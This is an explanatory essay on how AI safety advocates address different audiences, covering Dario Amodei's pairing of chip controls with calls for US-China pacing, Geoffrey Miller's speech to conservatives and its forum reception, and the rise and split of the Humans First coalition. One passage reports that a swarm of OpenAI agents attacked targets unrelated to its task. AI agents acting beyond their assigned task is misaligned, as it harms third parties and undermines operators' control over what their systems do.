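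Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

That September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China. ABC News adds that OpenAI has also called for both protecting the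 American lead and cooperating with China on safety.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that does not sell AI models, makes the same pair of arguments. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends, among other things, that Congress ensure that "data centers can be constructed in America" and that the government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and "prepare verification measures". A shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents a longer American lead as a source of time and negotiating leverage.

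The Institute for Progress published both arguments in one set of recommendations, and Amodei put both in one essay, so neither organization hid one argument from the audience for the other. Chhabra chose what to emphasize in testimony to senators, which is easier to defend than changing a policy. It is still unclear whether both arguments can fit in one strategy.

### Three ways to reconcile them

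Chip controls could be a bargaining chip. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to obtain a deal in which both countries pace AI. A simple sum shows what such leverage requires. Let D be the value China expects from an agreement, N the value it expects without one, and c what chip controls cost it. If the controls stay in place whether or not China signs, it prefers the agreement when:

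D − c > N − c

The cost cancels out, so the controls give China no extra reason to sign. If the controls end when China signs, the condition becomes:

D > N − c

Now the agreement looks better by the full amount c. (If a slowdown made chips less valuable, c would be smaller under an agreement, and even permanent controls would give some leverage.) An advocate who calls the controls leverage therefore has to be willing to give up at least some of them. A security audience that supported the controls because it believed China must never have the chips would see giving them up as a betrayal. Allies may also hesitate to enforce controls that Washington might trade away, and companies may maintain relationships with their Chinese customers in the hope that the controls will be eased.

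A lead can also give a country time to slow down. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It estimated that tighter chip controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's essay argues that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The two periods are about the same length, so the United States could in principle slow down alone and use up its lead on safety. But it would then no longer be ahead, and the security audience was told that the purpose was to stay ahead.

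Amodei answers that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, because the gap can stay the same if both countries slow down together. An advocate could then tell both American audiences the same thing, but China would have to agree to remain behind. Salib doubts that China would ever agree to that, at least permanently. Anthropic is more hopeful, and writes that the prospects for engagement are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A large American lead could make China more willing to talk because it has less hope of winning, or less willing because any freeze would make its loss permanent. Neither view has much evidence yet.

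An advocate can tell one audience that the Chinese government is dangerous and another that an agreement with it could work, without contradiction, provided the agreement doesn't depend on goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes such an agreement, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties even though they distrusted each other. But an advocate can't consistently claim both that China will evade every form of inspection and that an agreement relying on inspection would protect people.

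### How critics and governments reacted

Amodei's essay drew criticism in China within two days. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow it down and openly seeking to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so the restrictions also hurt its rivals.

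Some Western critics saw the same tension. An earlier Amodei essay had framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, and The Decoder described that essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds a "deeper contradiction" in the September essay. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to decide the contest between nations. This objection concerns the essay's reasons, not its policies. Under the race argument, a more powerful American AI is protection, but under the argument for pacing it is a possible threat to Americans as well.

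Amodei can reply that both dangers are real and that their relative size depends on how fast AI advances and who leads. That position is consistent, but an audience can still accept only the half it prefers. The Center for American Progress reports that on September 8, four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and has claimed that regulation could let China overtake America.

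Opponents have used the same premise against other safety measures. In a statement defending California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, Amodei had to answer the claim that state regulation would hand China the lead. After the September essay, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *AI* (2026), the Patriot Post, a conservative news site, concluded that Amodei's own argument explained why a slowdown was nearly impossible.

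It's hard to tell how much of this resistance Anthropic's messages caused. Trump and Bessent had plenty of other reasons to want to beat China, and Bessent spoke before the essay came out. China's government would have objected to chip controls even if Amodei had never mentioned cooperation. A more modest criticism is that safety advocates who repeat the race argument give it authority among the officials they later need for a treaty. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the idea of a zero-sum race, traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the chips it runs on. An approach that could help verify a treaty thus also became a way to try to win the race.

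The two governments kept talking despite their rivalry. China's foreign ministry complained that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, but the next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue. On November 20, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. Four days before Trump's announcement, the Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down. Race rhetoric evidently doesn't rule out a limited agreement. It is unknown whether it makes a demanding one harder to reach, because nobody can observe the same negotiations without the rhetoric.

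The experiments by Kreps and colleagues suggest which of Amodei's statements could cause trouble later. Amodei now supports slowing down, after concluding that the 2023 pause proposals made little sense at the time. His objection was practical, that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. In the essay, he also attributes his change of mind to two developments. AI has begun to speed up its own development, he writes, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to its task. In the experiments, changing position hurt a speaker less if the original position was based on practical concerns or if outside circumstances prompted the change.

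Amodei's comparison with North Korea would be much harder to abandon. If China offered inspections in return for chips, an opponent of the deal could quote the comparison against anyone who supported it. A pledge to keep the controls until inspectors had confirmed China's compliance would be less risky, because it would state the condition for ending them.

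## A speech to conservatives read by other audiences

People can compare two of an advocate's statements only if they come across both. Amodei put the two arguments about China in one essay, but a speech made for one audience usually reaches another only if someone passes it on. In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who campaigns against advanced AI, gave a speech to conservatives in Washington. Within days, readers with quite different politics were criticizing it online.

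### How a message leaves its audience

Joshua Meyrowitz described the problem before the web existed, in *No Sense of Place* (1985). He argued that radio and television had merged social situations that used to be separate, as Marwick and boyd (2010) explain in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*. A speaker could no longer address each group separately in the style it expected. His main example, according to the textbook website A First Look, was the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael, whose broadcast speeches reached Black and white audiences at once.

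Marwick and boyd applied the idea to social media and called it context collapse. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and received 226 answers from 181 people. Some pictured friends or fans, some said they wrote for themselves, and some imagined an ideal reader much like themselves. The actual readers could be very different, since anyone could read a public post, and a user who passed it on could alter it or drop the author's name. Most posts reached only a few people, but the writers didn't know who those people were. Several respondents thought it inauthentic to write for an audience, which may help explain why people can resent a tailored message even when they agree with it.

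Online speech also lasts, is easy to copy, can reach a huge audience and turns up in searches, according to The Society Pages' *Context Collapse* (2013), which takes these four properties from boyd's work. People the speaker didn't mean to address can therefore come across a remark years after it was made.

A message spreads beyond its intended audience only when someone records or reposts it, someone chooses which part to pass on, and someone without the original audience's assumptions reads it. This happened to Mitt Romney during his 2012 presidential campaign. At a private fundraiser in May, he told wealthy donors that 47% of Americans depended on government and would vote for President Obama no matter what. An attendant secretly filmed the speech, and left-leaning news outlets published the video in September. The Society Pages' *The New 99* (2012) argues that the video showed a side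 of Romney meant for donors, and that viewers were wrong to take it for his "true" self. In response, Romney's campaign announced that it would admit news cameras to donor events that had been closed to them.

A political ally who hears the speech outside its original setting can object as strongly as a hostile reader. Miller's critics were mostly people who shared his fear of AI.

### What Miller told the conservatives

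The National Conservatism Conference is an annual gathering of politicians, writers and activists on the American right. About 1,200 people registered in 2025, including many who worked in the Trump administration. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text of Miller's speech, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, would be AI vastly smarter than all humans together. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent.

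He began with extinction, the danger he considers most severe, and put its probability at well over 50%. He then said that many people seem strangely unconcerned about it, so he would spend the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. Because he had stated his main worry and explained why he was moving on, listeners could not fairly accuse him of hiding his real motive behind a talk about families.

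The other reasons were education, work, marriage and religion. He argued that students already use AI to avoid learning, and that future AI tutors would give the industry control over what children believe. He said machines would take every job, including the new ones, and leave families dependent on government payments. Artificial girlfriends and boyfriends would be so attractive that young people would stop marrying. He also said that developers who had lost traditional religion were building a false god out of silicon.

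Miller asked for a worldwide halt to ASI development, backed by strict regulation and treaties. He also answered the objection that China would build ASI if America didn't. In his view, the two countries are racing toward disaster because ASI would take power from whichever government built it, and both will have reason to stop once they understand this. Miller told a nationalist audience that nobody could win the race, while many advocates tell such audiences that America must win it.

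He tailored his choice of villains much more heavily. He said the tutors would teach "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values" (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits). He compared ASIs to immigrants who would take American jobs, refuse to assimilate and multiply faster than the native population. He called most American AI developers "liberal Bay Area atheists" and said the industry's lobbyists wanted the administration to let "our political enemies" summon demons. Besides laws, he wanted a campaign to shame and ostracize anyone who tried to build ASI, as traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith".

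### From the conference to the forums

The speech first reached outsiders through a September 6 report in The Verge, a technology news site. The version carried by the Institute for Family Studies, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), opens with Miller "berating" an executive of the software company Palantir from the audience of a later panel. The reporter's phrase "holy war" doesn't appear in Miller's text, although the line about apostates probably inspired it.

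Another AI safety campaigner then posted excerpts from the report on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community devoted to clearer reasoning whose members did much of the early work on AI extinction risk. The excerpts emphasized Miller's attacks on the industry and left out most of what he had said about extinction and China. They started an argument on LessWrong, and Miller complained that people were judging a talk they hadn't read.

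On September 11, Miller posted the full text on both forums, using the name geoffreymiller on LessWrong. In his introduction, he called AI "a human issue, not a partisan issue" and observed that most AI safety advocates lean left and neglect potential allies on the right. He asked for advice on reaching conservatives more effectively. Because readers had the full text, selective quotation can't explain the objections that followed.

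### What the readers objected to

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, had expected to praise the post, because appealing to conservatives in their own language seemed like a good goal. But the speech listed "Rationalists" among the people who put their faith in ASI instead of religion, alongside venture capitalists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Sotala thought that anyone persuaded by the speech would discount the people who had worked hardest to understand AI safety.

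Hersh and Schaffner measured how outsiders penalize the speaker, whereas Sotala feared that the intended audience would think less of the speaker's allies. For example, a conservative senator who had heard Miller's speech might trust a rationalist researcher less when that researcher later testified.

Miller replied that the stigma was deliberate. He argued that regulation and treaties would not be enough, so advocates also had to stigmatize everyone associated with building such systems. He thought technical safety research would not slow the industry down and that companies often used it to look responsible. The two sides therefore disagreed about strategy as well as tone, in particular about whether safety researchers at AI companies were part of the solution. A politer speech would have hidden that disagreement for longer but would not have resolved it.

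Other readers compared what Miller told the two audiences about himself. One was surprised that he called himself a rationalist on the forum after attacking rationalists in Washington. Another asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and thought that pretending to would be "a bit disrespectful and manipulative". Miller answered that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now agnostic. He accepted modest genetic selection to make people healthier, but opposed replacing humanity with machines. He also thought atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

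The answer is candid, and much of the speech expressed his own views. But an agnostic who speaks of "our faith" claims a belief he doesn't hold, and "your faith" would have worked just as well in the argument. There is no sign that any conservative listener noticed the difference or would have minded.

Sotala also disputed the speech's claim that the big AI companies want users to form their most important relationships with AI. He knew of little evidence for this outside Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. After another reader mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's plans for Meta, Sotala conceded that the description fitted two companies to some extent. Readers who follow the industry closely may reject a claim that a conference audience would easily accept.

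Some readers defended the speech. One argued that it introduced a new audience to the idea of extinction risk and would make it easier for safety researchers to talk to conservatives, but also wanted Miller to build ties with other communities. The reaction was not mainly hostile even among effective altruists, since Miller's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum received only nine comments and 93 points, more than twice the score of either his previous post there or his next one.

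### What would stop liberals from concluding the reverse?

Sotala's sharpest objection was that Miller wrote in the introduction that he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue, but then told conservatives in the speech that their political opponents were pushing it. Sotala asked what would stop liberals from drawing the opposite conclusion. Some might decide that if AI could be used against conservatives in the ways Miller described, they should build it. Others might have no opinion on AI and assume that if conservatives hated it as a "leftist globalist issue", a good leftist should support it.

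Miller agreed that AI safety should not become "a Lefty thing" or "a Righty thing". He replied that advocates should prevent this by finding arguments that appeal about equally strongly to people with different political and religious values, using the concerns each group already has. Conservatives on average care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so to get their attention he had stressed how ASI would undermine both. Liberals may care more about economic inequality, so describing the gap between future AI trillionaires and ordinary unemployed people might work better with them.

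This is a reasonable defense of moral reframing if the speaker believes both arguments. But Sotala asked about blame, and the reply doesn't mention it. Miller could show a liberal everything he said about work and marriage without much embarrassment, but he could hardly show them the passage about "our political enemies", because it is about people like them.

Sotala proposed a version that would pass this test. Miller could have told the audience that even liberals were now worried about people who form delusional attachments to chatbots, and that the two sides agreed on this issue. It still appeals to the sanctity of marriage, but it presents liberals as surprising allies. It might have drawn less applause, since it gives the audience nobody to be angry with. Miller believes anger at the developers is the main source of pressure on them. Nobody has tested the two versions against each other.

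The two arguments in Miller's reply are also less compatible than he suggests. In his speech, he attacked the companies' plan to pay most of their revenue to the government, which would distribute it to everyone, and warned that every mother would become "a welfare queen". A liberal alarmed by AI trillionaires would probably want a similar plan. That liberal and Miller's conservative listener might still agree to stop ASI, but if it arrived anyway, they would want opposite things from the government.

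Some of Miller's reasons could lead conservatives to a different remedy. If they object to AI tutors because the tutors would teach liberal values, a tutor that taught conservative values would solve the problem. A LessWrong reader had made this point about the earlier excerpts, predicting that many of the critics at the conference would be satisfied once a major company offered an AI that reflected their politics. Such an AI would be no less likely to escape human control. Miller's arguments about jobs and extinction don't have this weakness, because they apply whatever the AI's politics.

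The reaction that Sotala feared could arise in two ways. A liberal who wanted to build ASI to annoy conservatives would have to believe Miller about the tutors and ignore him about extinction, which seems an unusual combination. It is more plausible that people would form their opinion in response to what the other party thinks. The backlash that Shelton found against television ads may be a reaction to party labels more than to arguments, and Miller's speech displayed its label prominently.

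### Why reporters prefer the partisan lines

The Verge's decision to open with a confrontation fits a pattern that García-Jimeno and Yildirim (2024) studied in US Senate elections in *Persuasion and Dissuasion in Political Campaigns*. They assume that candidates want reporters to cover moderate statements aimed at undecided voters, while reporters prefer fiery ones aimed at loyal supporters. If candidates always spoke to their base, reporters would always turn up, but then candidates would stick to moderate statements, so both sides have to be somewhat unpredictable.

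The study covers 415 races between 1980 and 2012, with 210,848 newspaper articles and 4,076 polls. García-Jimeno and Yildirim identified which of the 1,000 most common two- and three-word phrases in the coverage of each race appeared mainly in articles about one candidate. They counted an article with many of these phrases as a report of speech to that candidate's core supporters. The measure is rough because a phrase can appear mainly in one candidate's coverage for other reasons, such as naming the candidate's home town.

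They then used sports schedules to separate the effect of coverage from everything else that moves polls. Fewer outlets covered a Senate race when there were more big games, and the baseball schedule is unrelated to a candidate's strategy.

The parties differed considerably.

| Estimate | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements aimed at core supporters | 56% | 45% |
| Gain from core supporters if that share rises by a tenth for a month | 3.3 points | 0.8 points |
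| Loss among swing voters for each such statement a newspaper reports | 0.69 points | 0.18 points |
| Chance that a given outlet reports on the candidate on a given day | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Democrats gained more than Republicans from rousing their base, perhaps because their supporters are less likely to vote without encouragement. They also lost more when the press reported it. The estimated Republican gain was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

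On these figures, very little coverage is enough to cancel a gain. The model treats each outlet on each day as a separate occasion for a statement, so raising the Democratic share by a tenth would add about 208 partisan statements in a month. Newspapers would report roughly four of them. The candidate would lose about 2.6 points among swing voters from those four reports, and would also forgo the roughly 0.7 points that four reports of moderate statements would have gained. Together, these losses cancel the 3.3 points gained from core supporters.

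However, the model requires the gains and losses to balance. García-Jimeno and Yildirim calculated how many swing voters a partisan report must drive away if candidates were dividing their statements as well as they could, but they did not observe those voters leaving. They also assume that the media prefer partisan speech and test this only indirectly, although Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, presents it as a finding. The test results mostly matched their predictions. When sports distracted the press, a larger share of the reported statements was aimed at core supporters, as expected if candidates speak more freely when fewer reporters are listening.

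"When you try to appeal to one group you may end up alienating another," Yildirim told the magazine. The estimates describe Senate candidates, whose core supporters in the model may stay at home but never change sides. The party difference therefore may not mean that a warning about AI would lose fewer swing voters in Republican language than in Democratic language. Miller's critics already wanted protection from dangerous AI, and he risked losing their willingness to work with him and vouch for him, rather than their votes.

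As far as anyone can tell, even this loss was limited to criticism. No organization is known to have cut ties with Miller over the speech, and no poll measured liberals' views of AI before and after it. The benefits are just as uncertain. Miller reported good questions from the audience, many useful conversations and interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's podcast. Allen had already turned against AI, so the interview is better evidence that Miller found an ally than that he changed anyone's mind.

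## Humans First: one organization with a left wing and a right wing

Joe Allen has said he began discussing a new organization with AI safety advocates in the summer of 2025, shortly before he interviewed Miller. Miller had spoken to conservatives himself and then had to explain the speech to everyone else. The organization, Humans First, had separate leaders for the left and the right, so neither side's leaders had to win over the other side's followers. It launched in March 2026, and the two sides split within two months.

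### Founders, money and messengers

Allen worked as a concert rigger and later covered technology for War Room, Steve Bannon's podcast. He mainly objects to transhumanism. He thinks it should trouble Christians because it places human invention above God's creation. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he had summed up this view as "Humans First" by May 2025. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Allen didn't share their fear that AI would ruin humanity, but he thought their warnings, even if exaggerated, could support a mass movement.

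In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California, and the center lent it money to start. The center itself had received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, an EA funder now called Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backs that funder. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.)

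To find a leader for the conservative half, people at the center consulted Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, and others. Steinhauser had been an organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and he suggested Amy Kremer, who had run national bus tours for the movement. Kremer had also founded several groups that supported Donald Trump. She helped obtain the permit for the rally on January 6, 2021 that preceded the attack on the US Capitol, though she took no part in the attack.

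Alexander McCoy led the left coalition. He was a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for the group, came from the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change and opposed Trump.

Kremer supports Trump and McCoy worked to defeat him, so neither leader had to pretend to believe anything. But the record that qualified each of them to speak to one side was likely to put off the other, which made it risky to have both in one organization.

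### What the two audiences heard

Kremer set out the conservative version in an April 8 column for The Washington Times (2026), shortly before the split. The best record of the left's version comes from a March town hall in a Manhattan church, covered by NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* and the independent news site Spitfire News.

| | Manhattan town hall | Kremer's column |
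|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | Billionaires and "tyrants" | Tech billionaires who silenced Trump, and "globalists" who want to sell chips to China |
| What is at stake | Democratic control of AI | The independence of Trump's movement, jobs, children |
| What should happen | Politicians should refuse money from big AI companies | Politicians should pass "commonsense regulations and safeguards" |
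| Extinction | Organizers suggested that AI could outsmart people and kill everyone | Losing control of AI threatens human extinction |

The two versions give different reasons, but they blame many of the same companies and make compatible demands. Both also mention extinction, so it would be hard to argue that the group hid the Center for AI Safety's main worry from either side. A conservative who read a transcript of the Manhattan meeting might have disliked the people there but would have found little that contradicted the column.

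Neither version included much about where the group came from. The note about Kremer at the end of the column mentions Women for Trump but not the Center for AI Safety. In Manhattan, an organizer explained the center's role when a reporter asked about funding.

### The Manhattan meeting through a progressive reporter's eyes

NBC News counted close to 75 people with a wide range of political views at the town hall. Spitfire News reported more than fifty, said the audience seemed to lean liberal, and mentioned merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. All three organizers who spoke had a background on the left. Allen sat silently in a back corner.

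Humans First did not hide him. Its social media accounts were full of Trump supporters, and the speakers stressed that the group was nonpartisan. McCoy talked about making "weird bedfellows" in the fight against the AI industry. Still, someone who walked in without knowing the group would have heard from only one of the two coalitions.

The reporter had a more serious concern about a bill in Florida. Humans First had held town halls in four Florida cities in its first week of touring, partly to support Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed Florida AI Bill of Rights. The bill would have barred children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. The state senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez said the house would not vote on it. Kremer led a group to Perez's office to demand that he pass it.

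To apply such a rule, a company has to find out which users are children, and it may do so by asking everyone, adults included, for government identification. Opponents of age verification fear that the resulting databases would link people's names to what they do online, and hackers have already obtained such data on tens of thousands of people. At the Manhattan meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. The organizers mentioned the Florida bill briefly when they took questions but otherwise avoided age verification. When the reporter asked Allen about the backlash to such laws, he dismissed it with an expletive.

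The organizers named the bill but left out the part the audience would have minded most. Spitfire News wrote that the bill would "likely" require surveillance. Whether it would depends on how companies would check ages. If they asked for identification, no wording could have reconciled a Florida parent who wanted the check with a New Yorker who feared it. A more candid speech would have revealed this disagreement before the group asked progressives to support the bill.

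Enforcement was another difficulty. Spitfire News observed that such bills need Democratic votes, but the Trump administration or governors like DeSantis would then decide how to apply them. Its example was the Kids Online Safety Act, whose Republican co-sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, had strongly hinted that it would keep children away from information about transgender people. A Humans First organizer had praised Blackburn's plan for national AI rules, and Kremer's column praised her too. Progressives may see a risk in giving her more influence, even if they like the plan's text.

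The article also raised doubts about the sponsor, citing an earlier Politico report that critics saw the Center for AI Safety and similar groups as a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which the groups disputed. Even so, the reporter was glad that Humans First had brought people together, and described the people at the meeting as thoughtful and kind. The left's discovery of the right wing thus led to one skeptical but fairly friendly article.

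### The essay that reached millions

The attack from the right began half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, shared an essay about Humans First by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops advanced AI, shared the post and called the essay "troubling".

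*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from Schachtel's newsletter The Dossier, sets out the accusation in full and shares passages with the essay that Sacks posted. It argues that conservatives distrust the AI rules EA donors want because those donors are Bay Area progressives. In its account, the movement needed an organization that did not look like its own to pass those rules while Trump was in power, so staff of the Center for AI Safety created one, left their employer out of its publicity and recruited Allen to vouch for it. It warns that conservatives who then supported regulation would find that a group with no conservatives in it was writing and enforcing the rules.

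Schachtel was right about who founded the group. Ornstein told NBC News that the center had incubated Humans First and lent it money, to be repaid from donations. Admitting this when a reporter asks is better than denying it, but it still leaves most supporters uninformed. The charge of astroturfing is fair to that extent, because a professional organization set up a grassroots group and played down its own role.

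Schachtel's account of Allen is weaker, because Allen had been warning conservatives about AI for years and used the phrase "Humans First" before the group existed. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen told NBC News. Schachtel also cited Allen's presence at a cross-party meeting in New Orleans, which The Verge reported on too, as evidence of recruitment, but it shows only that several groups wanted to work with him. Schachtel conceded that the AI skepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck "might be fairly perceived as genuine", and said the organizers had "harvested" such opinions instead of creating them. That accuses the organizers of opportunism, and it can be true even if every speaker is sincere.

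Schachtel's claim about censorship has the least support. The article cites no proposal by Humans First to restrict what AI systems may say. The group's main campaign at the time asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. A group created to serve Moskovitz would be unlikely to start with that campaign.

The Center for AI Safety responded that AI safety would be better off with less influence from EA. This response distanced the center from EA but did not explain why its staff had founded a group for conservatives. A simple account of how Allen and the center came to work together would have been more useful, and Transformer's later reporting suggests that the center could have given one.

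Transformer also identified Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, whose sister organization, the Innovation Council, promotes Trump's plan to speed up AI development and cut regulation. It isn't clear whether Schachtel already had this role in March, when NBC News introduced him only as a conservative writer. The role is a reason to be careful with the parts of the essay that rest on guesses about motive, though it doesn't cast doubt on the incorporation papers.

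### The split

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". Kremer became its chair, and the left coalition was to become a separate organization. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer called the original plan good in theory but said it "just wasn't going to work" in practice. She said the left and right use different words and organize differently.

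Kremer gave Transformer a fuller explanation. Members of a movement have to trust its leaders, and her followers and McCoy's disagreed about Trump and Harris. An official tie would make each leader look suspect to their own followers. By this reasoning, McCoy's record hurt Kremer's standing with conservatives more than anything either of them said about AI. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, likewise attributes the split to the sides' different political languages.

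In Transformer's view, criticism from the right also played a significant part. It was not widespread and appeared mostly in posts on X and private conversations in Washington, but some of the critics could reach the president, who tends to distrust groups friendly with Democrats. The two explanations are compatible. Kremer's followers might have objected to McCoy eventually, and the criticism gave Kremer a reason to act before they did. No survey or resignation letter shows that ordinary members had objected by April.

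The split led to the departure of the two men who had most clearly stood for cooperation. Allen left because he didn't want to belong to either party's camp. He admitted that nonpartisanship might be a pipe dream, but added, "I've never been too shy about hitting the pipe." McCoy worked on setting up the separate left-wing group before leaving too. As of August, that group was still not fully independent, and neither side had announced an executive director.

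The conservative side moved faster. It took on six advisers and staff members, many of them from Trump's campaigns. Its Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a document falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020. Transformer wrote that two coalitions under one name would differ little in practice from two separate groups. But the right kept the name, the website and the publicity, and the left had to start again.

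### Attacks on the conservative group

The new label did help Humans First reach the White House. On May 18, Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) described a letter in which Kremer, Bannon, Steinhauser and dozens of other Trump supporters urged Trump to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies released them. AI safety groups want something close to this, but the prevailing view in the White House was against it. Trump eventually signed a weaker oversight order, which Kremer called a win. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the order, but a letter from McCoy would probably have contributed less.

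Questions about EA continued despite the label. On the day the letter came out, the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined, and that it had taken no money from Moskovitz.

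That last statement can be true without settling the question, because the group had borrowed from an organization that Moskovitz's money had helped to build. Kremer later told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not reveal its size. She also said she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, which supports her claim that she was not a knowing front for it. It also means that she knew little about the movement her critics would ask her about when she agreed to lead the conservative coalition.

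In June, Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?* that Humans First organized online through Action Network, a platform for progressive groups. A researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center had found Action Network named in the group's privacy policy. Berrien also pointed to staff members who had worked for Sunrise and the Harris campaign, and interpreted the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" position. The nonpartisan description actually came first, in March, and the group replaced it with the conservative one in April. But a reader who saw both could easily see a contradiction that had not existed before the rebranding.

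The same thing happened on a larger scale in July. Humans First had called a national day of protest against data centers, the buildings that house the computers for AI. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for rallies in at least 13 places to give a voice to "grassroots Americans, particularly grassroots conservatives". The group let local organizers sign up on their own.

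WCBM's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), drawing on a Fox News investigation, named an Illinois Green Party chapter and a Green congressional candidate among the protest organizers. It also noted signs against the immigration agency ICE at a protest in California. Fox found that few people attended five of the protests. The article called the group's description of itself as conservative "a lie".

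A Green Party organizer would have been evidence under the March label that the movement was nonpartisan, but under the April label the same organizer looked like proof of deception. Humans First had made its message fit conservatives better, but it was also claiming more about its supporters than it could control.

The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* defended the group from a left-wing perspective. It accepted Schachtel's account of the founding but called the transfer to conservatives "coalition-building, not deceit". The distinction depends on what the conservatives knew when they joined. An organization that openly helps people with their own complaint is building a coalition. If those people first learn of the help from an opponent, they may feel used, even if they would have accepted it.

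Some critics on the right contradicted each other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared a thread that presented Humans First as a socialist group in disguise. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of an industry-funded super PAC, compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. The thread implied that she was a front for the left, while Leamer's comparison implied that she was a dangerous right-wing populist. Opponents can use both attacks because they don't have to explain to the same members how they fit together.

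### A protest in New Jersey

Transformer sent a reporter to one of the July protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where residents were trying to stop the company CoreWeave from building a data center. The more than 30 protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Apart from the organizer, nobody the reporter spoke to seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name.

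The organizer, Renee Spaziani, learned of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. Before the protest, some progressives had e-mailed her that they feared Humans First supported white nationalism, war and attacks on women's rights. She had replied that she belonged to neither side and kept to the subject of the data center. Nobody knows whether any of them stayed home. Those who came marched to the site, and despite the storm, few left early.

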